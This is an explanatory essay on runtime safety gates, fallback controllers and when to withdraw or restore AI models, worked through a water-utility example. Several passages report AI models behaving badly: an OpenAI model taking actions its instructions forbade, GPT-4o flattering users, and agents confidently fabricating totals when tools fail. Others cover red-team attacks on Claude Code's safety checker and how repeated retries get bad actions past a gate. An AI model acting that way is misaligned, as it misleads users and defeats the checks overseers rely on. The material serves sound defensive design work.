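A gate that calculates whether to intervene can also interfere less than a simple cautious rule. In a test with four aircraft, the original collision-avoidance system kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart, just above the minimum separation, so they stayed closer to their intended routes. The SOTER drone's advanced controllers were in charge for more than 96% of the simulated time.

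These results resolve the complaint about waste only while the advanced controller is available. During a withdrawal, every drone trip would take 24 seconds instead of 14, and the operator could not recover the difference. An operator who expects a long withdrawal should therefore spend money on a better baseline controller, not just a better gate. Sha illustrates this with a list-sorting system that is guaranteed to be at least as fast as its slow, verified sorting program. Engineers can raise that minimum speed by verifying a faster program.

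### When no equation defines the region

Researchers now put general models behind such gates. *GURU* (2026) applies the Simplex pattern to a whole hierarchy of AI agents. Verified solvers and other conventional algorithms provide the fallback, and a rules engine selects which output to use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for physical systems that use such models, because completely verifying realistic ones is not yet possible.

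*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) widens what the gate checks. Most gates for cars look for collisions in the next few seconds. This one checks whether a high-level command would still let the car pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A water utility with a monthly legal limit on how much it can take from its wells could use the same idea to catch a schedule that might keep the tank full today but use up the allowance by the 20th.

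In each of these systems, a program can calculate at least some of an action's consequences. That is much harder for triage (sorting cases by urgency) or customer advice, because no equation predicts, for example, what will happen to a household after a model tells the residents that their water is fine.

According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), how to adapt methods like Simplex to language-model agents is an open question, because the failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise industrial operators, borrows Simplex's separation between the model and an independent check but acknowledges that it doesn't inherit the formal guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes that AI agents want to make to cloud systems. The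 gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but its judgement of whether a change makes sense is only probably right. A position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), argues that no single layer of checks can be enough, because nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail.

Parts of Simplex still work without an equation when an answer is much easier to check than to produce. In Sha's sorting example, a fast, unverified program rearranges a list, and a verified checker confirms that the order is right and no item is missing or altered. If the answer is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The water utility could check repair orders similarly. A program can confirm that every reported burst pipe has an order and that no crew has two jobs at once, but not that crews are going to the most urgent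 pipe first.

The operator can also limit how much harm any one action can do. Sha gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients press a button for more painkiller. Nobody can verify that a patient will use the button correctly, and an overdose could be fatal, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Capping the dose achieves this without anyone having to judge whether the patient is really in pain. Similarly, a utility could let a model issue refunds of up to $50 without checking the reasoning behind each one.

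For systems that change in separate steps, Sha and colleagues suggested measuring the safety margin by counting the hazardous steps between normal operation and harm. A child-proof cap on a medicine bottle adds a step, because the child has to push down before turning. If the model files a contamination report under billing, a clerk who reads the billing messages every hour adds a step before anyone gets hurt. The count is a rough guide, since an oddly worded message could mislead both the model and the clerk.

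### Choosing a narrow substitute

The town's utility has several options for finding contamination reports without the model, and it can prove different things about each.

| Substitute | How it works | What the utility can show in advance | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A program forwards any message that contains "smell", "petrol", "brown" or another listed word | Every message with a listed word reaches a person | "It tastes like my garage" |
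| Form | Every customer has to say whether the water's smell, taste or colour has changed | Every "yes" reaches a person | Customers who give up or tick the wrong box |
| Small single-purpose model | A classifier trained on old messages scores each new one | The share of known reports it finds in a test | Problems unlike any in the old messages |
| Queue for people | Staff read every message in order | The longest wait, for a given number of messages and staff | A report that a tired reader skims |

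Rules and forms are the easiest to verify because engineers can test every path through them. But these tests show only how the program handles certain words or checked boxes, not whether it catches reports of contaminated water. Adding more words to the list catches more of these reports but also sends staff more harmless messages. For example, adding "smell" would also forward complaints about smelly drains.

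The classifier will probably cope better with unusual wording, but the utility can only estimate how often it fails. If the classifier finds all n known reports in a test, the utility can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3 / n of similar reports. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a hundred therefore takes about 300 real reports, which would take 15 years to collect if the utility receives 20 a year. The classifier should also run on the utility's own computer, or the utility could lose it in the same ways as the general model.

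A queue for people has something close to a recoverable region, measured in unread messages instead of metres of water. Suppose 120 messages arrive each hour and nobody who reports contamination should wait more than two hours. Three employees can each read 40 messages an hour, but it takes an hour to get them to their desks. If B messages are unread when the utility calls them in, B + 120 will be waiting when they start, and the next message to arrive will wait

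(B + 120) / 120 hours.

For this to be at most two hours, B can't be more than 120, so the utility has to call the staff in before the backlog passes 120. With only two employees, the backlog would grow by 40 messages an hour, and they would eventually miss the limit however early they started. The calculation only ensures that someone reads each message in time, and that person could still fail to recognise a contamination report.

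The utility could combine these substitutes by having staff first read messages with a listed word, a ticked box or a high score, and then read the rest. If there are enough readers, a report that all three checks miss still reaches a person within the time limit.

Advice is harder to replace than sorting, because the substitute has to give the customer an answer. Staff can check and approve standard answers in advance, but a program may still send the wrong one. For example, advice to boil water is suitable for bacterial contamination but not for petrol. For any report of a strange smell, the safest automatic answer is probably "Don't drink the water until we call you", which requires someone to make the call.

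## Deciding when to switch the model out and when to let it back

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes a gate as separating a model's capability from its authority. The operator has to choose the conditions for removing that authority and the conditions for restoring it.

### What a gate can observe

| Signal | What it can reveal at the water utility | What it misses |
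|---|---|---|
| State of the plant | A tank that is falling towards its limit | A wrong repair order, which doesn't change the tank level |
| Proposed action | A pump schedule that would drain the tank | A contamination report that the model files under billing |
| Response time | An outage or a shortage of capacity | A wrong answer that arrives quickly |
| Error rate | Requests that the provider's server rejects | A corrupt answer that arrives with a success code |

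A circuit breaker is a program that stops calling a component after too many failures. It usually triggers on response time and error rate, which show only whether the model is available. Tank levels and proposed schedules are better evidence of danger, but only if the gate can predict what will happen next.

The trigger also has to come early enough for the fallback to recover. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes the common mistake of treating every safe condition as one the fallback can recover from. At the neighbouring utility, a gate designed this way would wait until the tank fell to 1 metre instead of acting at 1.375 metres. The paper also requires the fallback to have more power over the equipment than the model, because otherwise the fallback can't undo what the model did. For example, the PLC must be able to close any drain valve the model can open.

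### False trips and missed faults

A gate can trip when nothing is wrong, or fail to trip when something is. Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad, and the gate stops 99% of bad actions and 1% of good ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are bad and the gate stops 99 of them. It also stops 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. The share of trips that are justified is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

If the neighbouring utility's model proposes an action every five minutes, staff will see about three false trips a day and a real one about every five weeks.

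That gate may still be worth having. Suppose an unnecessary switch to the PLC costs $30 in electricity and a drained tank costs $60,000. After a trip, the chance of a real fault is 1%, so ignoring the trip would cost $600 on average. The utility should switch every time, even though it will be wrong 99 times in 100. In general, switching pays when

p × C_fault > (1 − p) × C_trip,

where p is the chance that the fault is real, C_fault is the cost of ignoring a real fault, and C_trip is the cost of an unnecessary switch. If every trip also called out an engineer for $800, switching would no longer pay. A cheap fallback therefore lets the operator use a more sensitive gate.

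The gate could trip only after three alarms in a row, which would remove many false alarms. But the two extra checks take 10 minutes, so the neighbouring utility would have to raise its trigger from 1.375 metres to 1.625.

Anthropic has published both error rates for a widely used gate. Its coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands on a programmer's computer, and in "auto mode" a second AI model checks the riskier ones first. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous ones. Adding a slower check of the flagged actions cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because the 17% is based on only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

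If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, about 2% of the full system's blocks would be justified, compared with 0.1% for the fast filter alone. The second check is probably worth the extra misses for programmers, who would otherwise be interrupted constantly. The water utility might do better with the fast filter, because its false trips do so little harm.

### When the model can try again

After a block, Claude Code receives the reason and can try another approach. It stops and calls for a human after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms are tolerable because each one usually leads only to a retry. But Wan and colleagues explain in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that retries change what a gate's miss rate means.

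Consider a gate that tests each proposal separately and wrongly approves 5% of bad ones. If the model proposes k bad actions, the chance that the gate approves at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

That is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50. This can happen without any attempt to beat the gate, because planning programs routinely generate many candidates and use the first one that passes.

The calculation assumes that the gate's errors are independent. If they all came from the same wrong tank reading, the gate would approve every bad proposal or none, and the chance of approving at least one would stay at 5%. In the worst case the errors never coincide, and 10 tries give a 50% chance. For Claude Code, three equally dangerous attempts with independent errors would raise the chance of a miss from 17% to 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because the agent usually finds a safer approach after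 a block. The checker may well repeat the same error on each attempt too, since most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging whether the user's permission covered the action.

Wan and colleagues propose that the gate decide which actions are acceptable before the model chooses one. The gate calculates a set of allowed actions, and its error rate is the chance that the set contains any bad action. Suppose the neighbouring utility's level sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres in either direction. The gate should then allow "pumps off" only when the reading is at least 1.475 metres. At a reading of 1.45 metres, the gate would reject "pumps off" every time, even if the model proposed it 50 times.

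Their first theorem shows that the operator can guarantee a given level of risk for every possible model only by keeping the chance that the set contains a bad action within that level. A model can get a bad action past the gate only if the set contains one, and whenever it does, some possible model would pick it.

The guarantee depends on a no-bypass rule. The equipment carries out the model's choice only if it is in the allowed set, and otherwise the fallback takes over. The model has no other way to control the equipment, and nothing it writes can enlarge the set. A gate that relaxed its checks whenever the model reported high confidence would break the rule. Claude Code's checker follows a similar principle, since it receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations.

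Over a whole period of operation, the chance that the system breaks its limits is at most

Γ + Σε_t + η.

Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the range the gate allows for. ε_t is the chance that the gate miscalculates the set at decision t, and Σ adds these chances over all decisions. η is the chance that the engineers' safety case is wrong, for example because the fallback doesn't work as they expected.

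Suppose that over a year Γ is 0.5% and η is 0.1%. If the gate compares the reading with 1.475 metres, every ε_t is zero and the total risk is 0.6%. If it used random simulations with a one-in-a-million chance of error in each decision, the year's 105,120 decisions would add more than 10 percentage points to the risk. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a calculation that always gives the same answer for the same readings.

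None of the three terms depends on the model, so the bound still holds if the provider replaces the model overnight, even with a malicious one. A worse model would make unacceptable proposals more often, so the fallback would run more often and the utility would use more electricity.

Γ is easy to underestimate, though, because it has to cover all the gate's readings together. If a gate uses 13 independent readings and each is within its stated range 95% of the time, all 13 are in range only 51% of the time.

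### Situations the gate can't tell apart

Suppose the level sensor reads 2 metres. The reading may be correct, or the sensor may have frozen half an hour ago and the water may have since fallen to 1.25 metres. Leaving the pumps off is safe in the first case and dangerous in the second. If everything the gate measures is identical in both cases, a gate that allows "pumps off" 99% of the time in the first case will also allow it 99% of the time in the second.

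The second theorem in the paper by Wan and colleagues puts this as

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the chance that the gate gives a flawed set in the dangerous situation, and β is the chance that it refuses the action in the safe one. δ measures how well the gate's information separates the two situations. It is 0 if the information is the same in both and 1 if it always differs. If a weak clue makes δ 0.3, the two error rates still add up to at least 70%. A gate can't be both reliable and useful if it can't tell apart two situations that call for different decisions, and watching a frozen sensor for longer doesn't help it do so.

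The operator could add a second sensor of a different type, which would increase δ. A mechanical float switch that starts the pumps at 1.4 metres would make the dangerous case much less likely. The gate could also allow only actions acceptable in both cases, such as running the pumps for the next five minutes. If there are no such actions, the fallback has to take over, and it needs a working sensor of its own.

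Better information can help a checker catch more attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes attacks that the AI safety company Apollo Research designed to find weaknesses in Claude Code's checker. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checker more information, including whether a code repository was public. This matters because uploading code to a private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one can leak it. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

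Language tasks often don't meet the assumptions behind these theorems. Someone has to define which actions are acceptable in each situation, put limits on which situations are possible, and show that the fallback works. Wan and colleagues leave open how to do this. Their proof also covers only one gate, so a utility with separate gates for pumps, repair orders and messages would need a further argument.

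Suppose two customers write "the water's a bit off today", one because petrol has got into the pipe and the other only because of an old kettle. A gate based only on the message can't distinguish the two cases, so it will either miss some real reports or bother staff with harmless ones. The theory helps somewhat, because forwarding the message to a person is acceptable in both cases. It helps much less with wording a reply, because nobody can list all the acceptable sentences.

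Ramnauth and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that deployed systems built on foundation models, which include general models, typically lack certified operating regions and verified fallbacks with formal switching conditions. This is an informed judgement, because they reviewed the research literature but didn't count deployed systems. They also distinguish detecting a violation from preventing one. A filter that scores a reply only detects violations, unless a rule blocks the reply.

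Ramnauth and colleagues' own framework has such a rule. In one example, a user's frustration scores 0.82 out of 1, so the reply has to score at least 0.50 for empathy. A reply that scores 0.21 fails, and the model has to write another or use a prepared response. The retry calculation applies here too, because the model can keep rewriting until a reply passes. That is a good reason to set a low limit on the number of attempts, which the framework allows. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't give absolute guarantees, because it has to estimate both the state of the conversation and the boundary of acceptable behaviour.

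### Automatic triggers and human decisions

People are usually too slow to check every action, and they get worse at it as they review more requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

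The gap is large, though Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had none of their own work at stake. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, but they reject 39% of the plans it shows them. People may therefore do better with a few large decisions than with hundreds of small ones. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

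Withdrawing a model is a large decision, and sometimes only a person has grounds for making it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and encourage their anger and doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests had generally looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. By 27 April, it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day, and the process took about 24 hours.

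No automatic trigger would have caught this, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. But the case is also evidence against relying on people, since OpenAI had the testers' warning and chose to go by the numbers instead.

People can also be slow to recognise a fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated changes made Claude Code worse for different users at different times, so the complaints didn't match. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* adds that the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model directly, was unaffected, so a gate that monitored only the API would not have detected the problem.

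A utility could catch some declines of this kind with a daily test. Suppose it sends the model 50 old messages with known answers every morning, and the model normally gets 2% wrong. If the utility withdraws the model whenever it gets four or more wrong, it will withdraw a model that is working normally about once every eight weeks. If accuracy drops to 90%, the test has a 75% chance of catching the drop on any given day. The test messages should go through the same software as customers' messages, since the fault may be in that software rather than in the model.

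Other reasons for withdrawing the model won't show up in tests, such as a court order forbidding its use or an announcement by the provider that someone has broken into its systems. The utility needs to name someone who can withdraw a model that seems to be working perfectly, without having to prove a fault first.

An automatic alarm can be combined with a human decision, but the default when nobody answers matters. If the neighbouring utility required approval for every switch to the PLC, the model would stay in control until someone replied. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the opposite default at OpenAI, where staff must pause a training run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The second arrangement is better wherever using the fallback has little downside.

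### Returning control without rapid switching

If the neighbouring utility's gate gave control back to the model as soon as the tank returned to 1.375 metres, the pumps would restart about every 40 minutes at peak demand, which would add wear to the motors. The level would fall to 1.125 metres while the pumps started, then take half an hour to recover. Because electricity would not yet be cheap, the model would turn the pumps off, and the gate would trip again.

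*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robot controllers, where small fluctuations near a safety boundary turn a constraint on and off and wear out the machinery. The usual solution is hysteresis, or separate thresholds for leaving and returning. The utility could switch to the PLC at 1.375 metres and return control to the model only at 3 metres, about four hours later at peak demand. It could also set a minimum time in each mode, which Jäger and colleagues call a dwell time. At a water utility, this minimum should delay only the return to the model, never a switch to the PLC.

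Separate thresholds don't help if the gate's measurements are wrong. On 20 October 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had trouble with the load balancers that spread traffic across its servers in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that automatic health checks began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. Healthy equipment failed a check, passed the next and failed again, so the system kept removing it and putting it back. This switching overloaded the health checks, which then triggered the removal of more capacity.

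Engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy equipment back, and turned it back on at 2:09 p.m. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can automatically remove. A utility's staff also need a way to override a faulty gate. The AWS override kept everything in service, but the utility's should normally keep the PLC in control, because nothing checks the model when the gate is overridden.

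### Working through the backlog

Requests pile up while the model is away. Amazon Builders' Library's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* notes that a system needs double its capacity for an hour to catch up after an hour's outage. More generally, catching up takes

T = D × a / (c − a),

where D is the length of the outage, a is the rate at which new requests arrive, and c is the rate at which the model can answer them. Suppose the town's utility sends ten requests a minute and the provider allows 12. After an eight-hour outage, the model would need another 40 hours to catch up.

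Amazon's engineers often process new requests first, move old ones to a separate queue and delete any that no longer matter. The utility can delete requests for yesterday's pump schedules and let old billing questions wait. It shouldn't leave old contamination reports behind new ones, but staff should already have read those reports during the outage. The utility also has to enter the dispatcher's handwritten repair orders into the system before the model starts writing orders again, or two crews may turn up at the same pipe.

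A backlog can prevent recovery. During the October outage, an AWS program that manages servers had so many connections to renew that they expired before it could finish, and each failure added work to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines. The program had caught up by 5:28, but the engineers didn't begin to relax the limits until 11:23.

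### Returning after an outage or suspected misbehaviour

How much evidence the operator needs before restoring the model depends on why it was out of service.

| Reason for withdrawal | What to establish before return |
|---|---|
| Outage | The model is the same version as before, passes the daily test and has answered steadily for an hour |
| False trip | Someone has explained the alarm and fixed the gate |
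| New version from the provider | The model does well on the utility's own tasks while the fallback stays in control |
| Suspected misbehaviour | Staff know the likely cause, have checked the model's earlier work and have tested for the same behaviour |

The utility needs less evidence to restore the model after an outage than after misbehavior. A model that is still down won't answer, so an hour of normal answers is strong evidence that it has recovered. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, however, will look normal for hours or days at a time. By the 3 / n rule used earlier for the classifier, the utility would need about 3,000 tasks without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. Even then, the result would apply only to similar tasks.

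OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused and later restored access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model had taken actions that its instructions didn't allow. Staff turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task and can pause it.

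OpenAI then replayed a small set of the incidents with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported that there had been no serious circumvention since.

The replays are fairly weak evidence. There were few of them, and OpenAI points out that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, partly because the model's output is random. A model could therefore pass because the problem didn't come up that time. OpenAI also restored access to only a limited group and could pause it again, which was probably more important than the replays.

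In some simpler systems, engineers can calculate how much evidence is enough. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) studies controllers that learn to run systems described by linear equations. The fallback stays in charge until the learned controller has enough data to pass a certification threshold, and a proof shows that the fallback runs for only a small share of the total time. A utility has no such formula for repair orders, so it has to choose a standard and should write it down before an incident, when nobody is under pressure to get the model back.

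The model can also return in steps. It could first propose pump schedules while the PLC stays in control, then run one tank during the day, when staff are watching, and later run both. It should first get back the jobs where mistakes are easy to reverse.

A strict standard for return can discourage operators from withdrawing the model. If bringing it back takes three weeks, an operator who has doubts about it at 2 a.m. may leave it running. The utility could let anyone on duty withdraw the model until the end of the shift without giving a reason. A second person, preferably not the one responsible for the electricity budget, would then decide whether to order a full investigation or let the model return after the same checks it would get after an outage.

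## Fallback in AI agent systems as they are deployed

Ramnauth and colleagues observed that deployed agent systems typically lack a verified fallback controller. The companies that run these systems rely mostly on methods from cloud computing, such as retries, backup models and automatic cutoffs. These methods can keep an agent answering through an outage, but some make it harder for an operator to remove the model on purpose.

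### The parts of an agent system

A typical agent system in 2026 has six parts, and only some of them need a general model.

| Part | What it does | Does it need general reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Runs the general model | Yes |
| Gateway | Sends requests to a provider and can redirect them to another | No |
| Orchestrator | Gives the model a task, runs the tools it asks for and returns the results | Only when nobody knows the next step in advance |
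| Tools | Search records, send messages or create orders | No |
| Memory | Holds the current conversation, notes on past work and reference documents | Not to store them, but often to interpret them |
| Business systems | Hold customer accounts, repair orders and the crew rota | No |

The gateway only routes traffic and, unlike a gate, doesn't check the model's proposed actions.

As in Nowaczyk's fleet example, the model's main job is planning. At the water utility, the model might have to work out that "there's a fountain outside the bakery" means a burst pipe on Mill Lane. After that, the steps hardly vary: look up the valves, create a repair order, and book a crew. A dispatcher could start these steps from a form. But if the utility lets the model choose every step, none of this work can continue when the model is unavailable.

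### From retries to a human queue

For tools that fail, AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends a chain that runs from a second tool to a degraded mode and finally to a person. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends a similar chain of models, and advises telling users when quality has dropped. Both documents are design advice and give no results. With stored answers and fixed rules added, the usual ladder for customer messages looks like this:

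| Rung | What the utility does | What it loses | Does it shed general reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Sends the request to the same model again | Time | No |
| Second provider | Sends the request to another general model | Instructions tuned to the first model, and sometimes the conversation so far | No |
| Smaller or local model | Runs a weaker model on its own computer | Accuracy on hard cases | Only partly |
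| Stored answers | Sends a reply that staff approved earlier | Anything specific to the customer or to today | Yes |
| Fixed rules | Forwards every message that contains "petrol" | Cases that nobody foresaw | Yes |
| Human queue | Has staff read every message | Speed | Yes, and people do the reasoning instead |

Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes a system that uses only the top of this ladder. When a request to an OpenAI model fails, Salesforce's gateway can send it to the same model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If at least 40% of the traffic to OpenAI fails within 60 seconds, the gateway moves all OpenAI traffic to Azure. It switches back after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered. If an answer is slow, the gateway sends a second request and uses whichever answer arrives first.

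Salesforce credits this design with 99.99% availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year, but offers no measurements to support the figure. It also says model outages occur "at least once or twice a quarter". Wu's registry lists about eight OpenAI disruptions a month that lasted an hour or more, though many may have affected only some customers.

A gateway like this could undo a deliberate decision to withdraw a model. It switches providers on errors that include 401 and 403, the codes a server returns when it refuses access. Suppose the water utility had copied the design, and its staff cancelled their OpenAI access key to cut off a suspect model. The gateway would handle the refusals like an outage and switch to the same model on Azure.

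A local model protects against more kinds of loss because no provider can switch it off remotely. In *Disconnected but resilient* (Meyer and Larmanjat, 2026), two Google Cloud staff recommend that drones, robots and vehicles that lose their connection switch from Google's large Gemini model to its smaller Gemma model and keep the current context. They also suggest distillation, or training a small model to imitate a large one. The small model may share the large one's faults, so it may not help an operator who has stopped trusting the large model.

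Moving a conversation to another model is harder than moving a single request, because the backup also needs the earlier messages. Pandey and Singh (2026) tested this in *ContinuityBench* with 150 conversations in which the user mentions a fact early on, such as a favourite cuisine, and asks about it at the end. They made the first provider fail just as the final question arrived, and ran the test five times. When the backup received only the last message, it recalled the fact in none of the 750 cases, as expected, since it had no way to know the answer. When it received the whole conversation, it recalled the fact in 744. Pandey and Singh work for a company that makes a gateway that handles such switches. More surprisingly, an early version of the system worked almost perfectly with five conversations at once, but with 100 it mixed up their histories and the success rate fell to about 28%.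 At a utility, that bug could send one customer's details to another.

Even with the full history, the second model may behave differently. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had nine models finish conversations that other models had started. On a test of following instructions, switching changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, compared with letting the finishing model handle the whole conversation. About a quarter of the switches had a statistically significant effect, compared with the one in 20 or so expected by chance. Some models did better when a stronger model had started the conversation. The study didn't test instructions that a company had tuned to one model over months, where the loss could well be larger. Khraishi and colleagues advise replaying old conversations through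 the backup before relying on it, which a utility could do in an afternoon.

The software shouldn't always go down the ladder one rung at a time. If it tries each of the first three rungs three times and waits 30 seconds per attempt, it takes four and a half minutes to reach a stored answer. That delay is tolerable for a billing question. At the neighbouring utility with the small tank, the water could fall another 11 cm in that time, so the PLC has to take over based on the tank level alone. When staff suspect the model, they should skip straight to rules and people.

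### Retries and circuit breakers

A retry makes sense when a failure is brief and random, but if the provider is overloaded, retries add to the load. They also multiply when several layers of software each make their own. At the water utility, the repair-order program calls the orchestrator, the orchestrator calls the gateway, and the gateway calls the provider. If each of the three tries three times before it gives up, one request becomes

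3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

In a complete outage, retries at every layer could raise the utility's usual ten requests a minute to 270. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives an example in which retries across five layers multiply the load by 243, and it generally advises retrying in only one layer. That would limit the utility to 30 requests a minute. An agent can add its own retries by repeatedly calling a broken tool. On one benchmark cited in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials.

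Simultaneous retries are worse still. In one of Pandey and Singh's tests, 100 conversations switched together to a backup that accepted 15 requests a minute. The rejected conversations all retried after exactly two seconds, a rate of about 3,000 requests a minute, and the backup never recovered. The standard remedy is to double the wait after each failure and add a random delay. Pandey and Singh did this but capped the wait at 30 seconds, so 100 waiting conversations could still send 200 requests a minute. Spacing out retries can end a pile-up, but it doesn't increase the backup's capacity. Pandey and Singh used a different backup provider for their final tests.

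A circuit breaker cuts off the calls entirely. Microsoft's *Circuit breaker* describes three states, named after those of an electrical circuit:

- **Closed:** requests go through, and the breaker counts recent failures.
- **Open:** after too many failures, the breaker rejects every request immediately.
- **Half-open:** after a set time, the breaker lets a test request through.

The breaker closes if the test succeeds and reopens if it fails, according to Armeria's *Circuit breaker*, the documentation for a programming toolkit. In its agent guidance, AWS suggests opening the breaker when half of the requests in 60 seconds fail or five in a row time out, and testing every 30 seconds. With those settings, an open breaker would reduce the utility's 270 requests a minute to two. But the 50% threshold suits busy services better. The utility's contamination check sends only two requests a minute,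 so a single failure would open its breaker.

AWS gives conflicting advice about circuit breakers. In its guidance on tool failures, it calls these automatic cutoffs "the single most effective control" against cascading failure. In its article on retries, it warns that breakers are hard to test and can delay recovery, and it prefers a token bucket, which gives each program a small allowance of retries that refills at a fixed rate. When the allowance runs out, the program can still send new requests but can retry only as fast as the allowance refills. Neither document gives measurements that would settle the disagreement.

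Staff can use the breaker as an off switch when they want to withdraw a model deliberately. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends letting administrators force it open. They would also have to turn off the half-open test, or the breaker would reconnect a model they distrust as soon as it answered one request.

### What agents do when a tool fails

A circuit breaker reacts to errors, but a tool can return incomplete data without raising one. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), an agent that was asked for total revenue received only half of the rows and reported $32,000 as the total for all of them, when the correct total was $48,750.

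Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 tasks on real files, databases and a local web server, and made tools fail in nine ways. Over 2,100 runs, the share of correct answers ranged from 19% to 68% depending on the agent, and the share of runs that ended in a confident false answer ranged from 6% to 26%. The type of failure mattered more than the model. When a tool returned partial data, 38% of runs ended in a false answer. When the computer denied access to a file, 15% did, and in 78% the agent reported that it had no result.

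Operators can address this without changing the model by making tools report an error when their results are incomplete. If the utility's valve database returns only 12 of the 24 valves it holds for a street, the tool should report an error instead of passing the 12 along. Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor that compared the agent's answers with what the tools had returned. It raised the share of correct answers from 46% to 56% and cut the share of false ones from 17% to 11%. Some of these checks are ordinary code, which would keep working if the general model were withdrawn. But the monitor also used a second, stronger general model, which the operator might lose too.

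A larger model doesn't necessarily handle tool failures better. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight models, one six times the size of the other, in three agent frameworks. They based the mix of failures on problem reports about real tools. Across 1,350 runs, tool failures lowered the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no more of its score than the smaller one. The test was harsh, since 91% of the failures were permanent, and it covered only one model family. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) did find differences between agents, with the best of five passing 105 of 120 failure tests and the weakest passing 77. When agents failed, most often they confidently used wrong data rather than crashing.

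Most of these experiments test what happens when tools fail while the model keeps running. AgentChaos is an exception. It disrupted the connection to the model and lowered the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by up to 50 percentage points, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery*. That shows how much an agent depends on its model, but these experiments don't measure how well a service runs on rules and people, which an operator planning for the model's withdrawal needs to know.

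### A repair order interrupted midway

At 1:10 p.m., an agent at the water utility starts arranging the repair on Mill Lane. It creates a repair order, texts 40 households that their water will be off from 2 p.m., and requests a crew from the rota system. The model goes offline before the rota system responds. The agent would have reserved a repair clamp next.

The dispatcher finds an order marked "in progress" and can't tell whether a crew is coming. A customer had also told the agent in a message that someone on the street uses a dialysis machine at home. This was recorded only in the agent's context, the text the model was working from, so the dispatcher doesn't know to call the house before closing the valve.

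Developers can't just write a recovery program for every case like this. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out, an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so they would have to foresee every path it might take. Three more general remedies work together:

- **Logged steps.** The orchestrator records each action before sending it and records the reply afterwards.
- **Repeatable actions.** Each request carries a unique label, called an idempotency key. The receiving system carries out each key only once, so sending the request again is harmless.
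- **Compensating actions.** For each action that someone may need to reverse, the utility defines a second action that offsets it, such as cancelling a booking.

| Step | What the log shows | What the dispatcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Create the repair order | Confirmed | Keeps it |
| Text 40 households | Confirmed | Texts a correction if the repair can't start at 2 p.m. |
| Book a crew | Sent at 1:12, no reply | Resends the request with its original key |
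| Reserve a clamp | Not started | Phones the storeroom |

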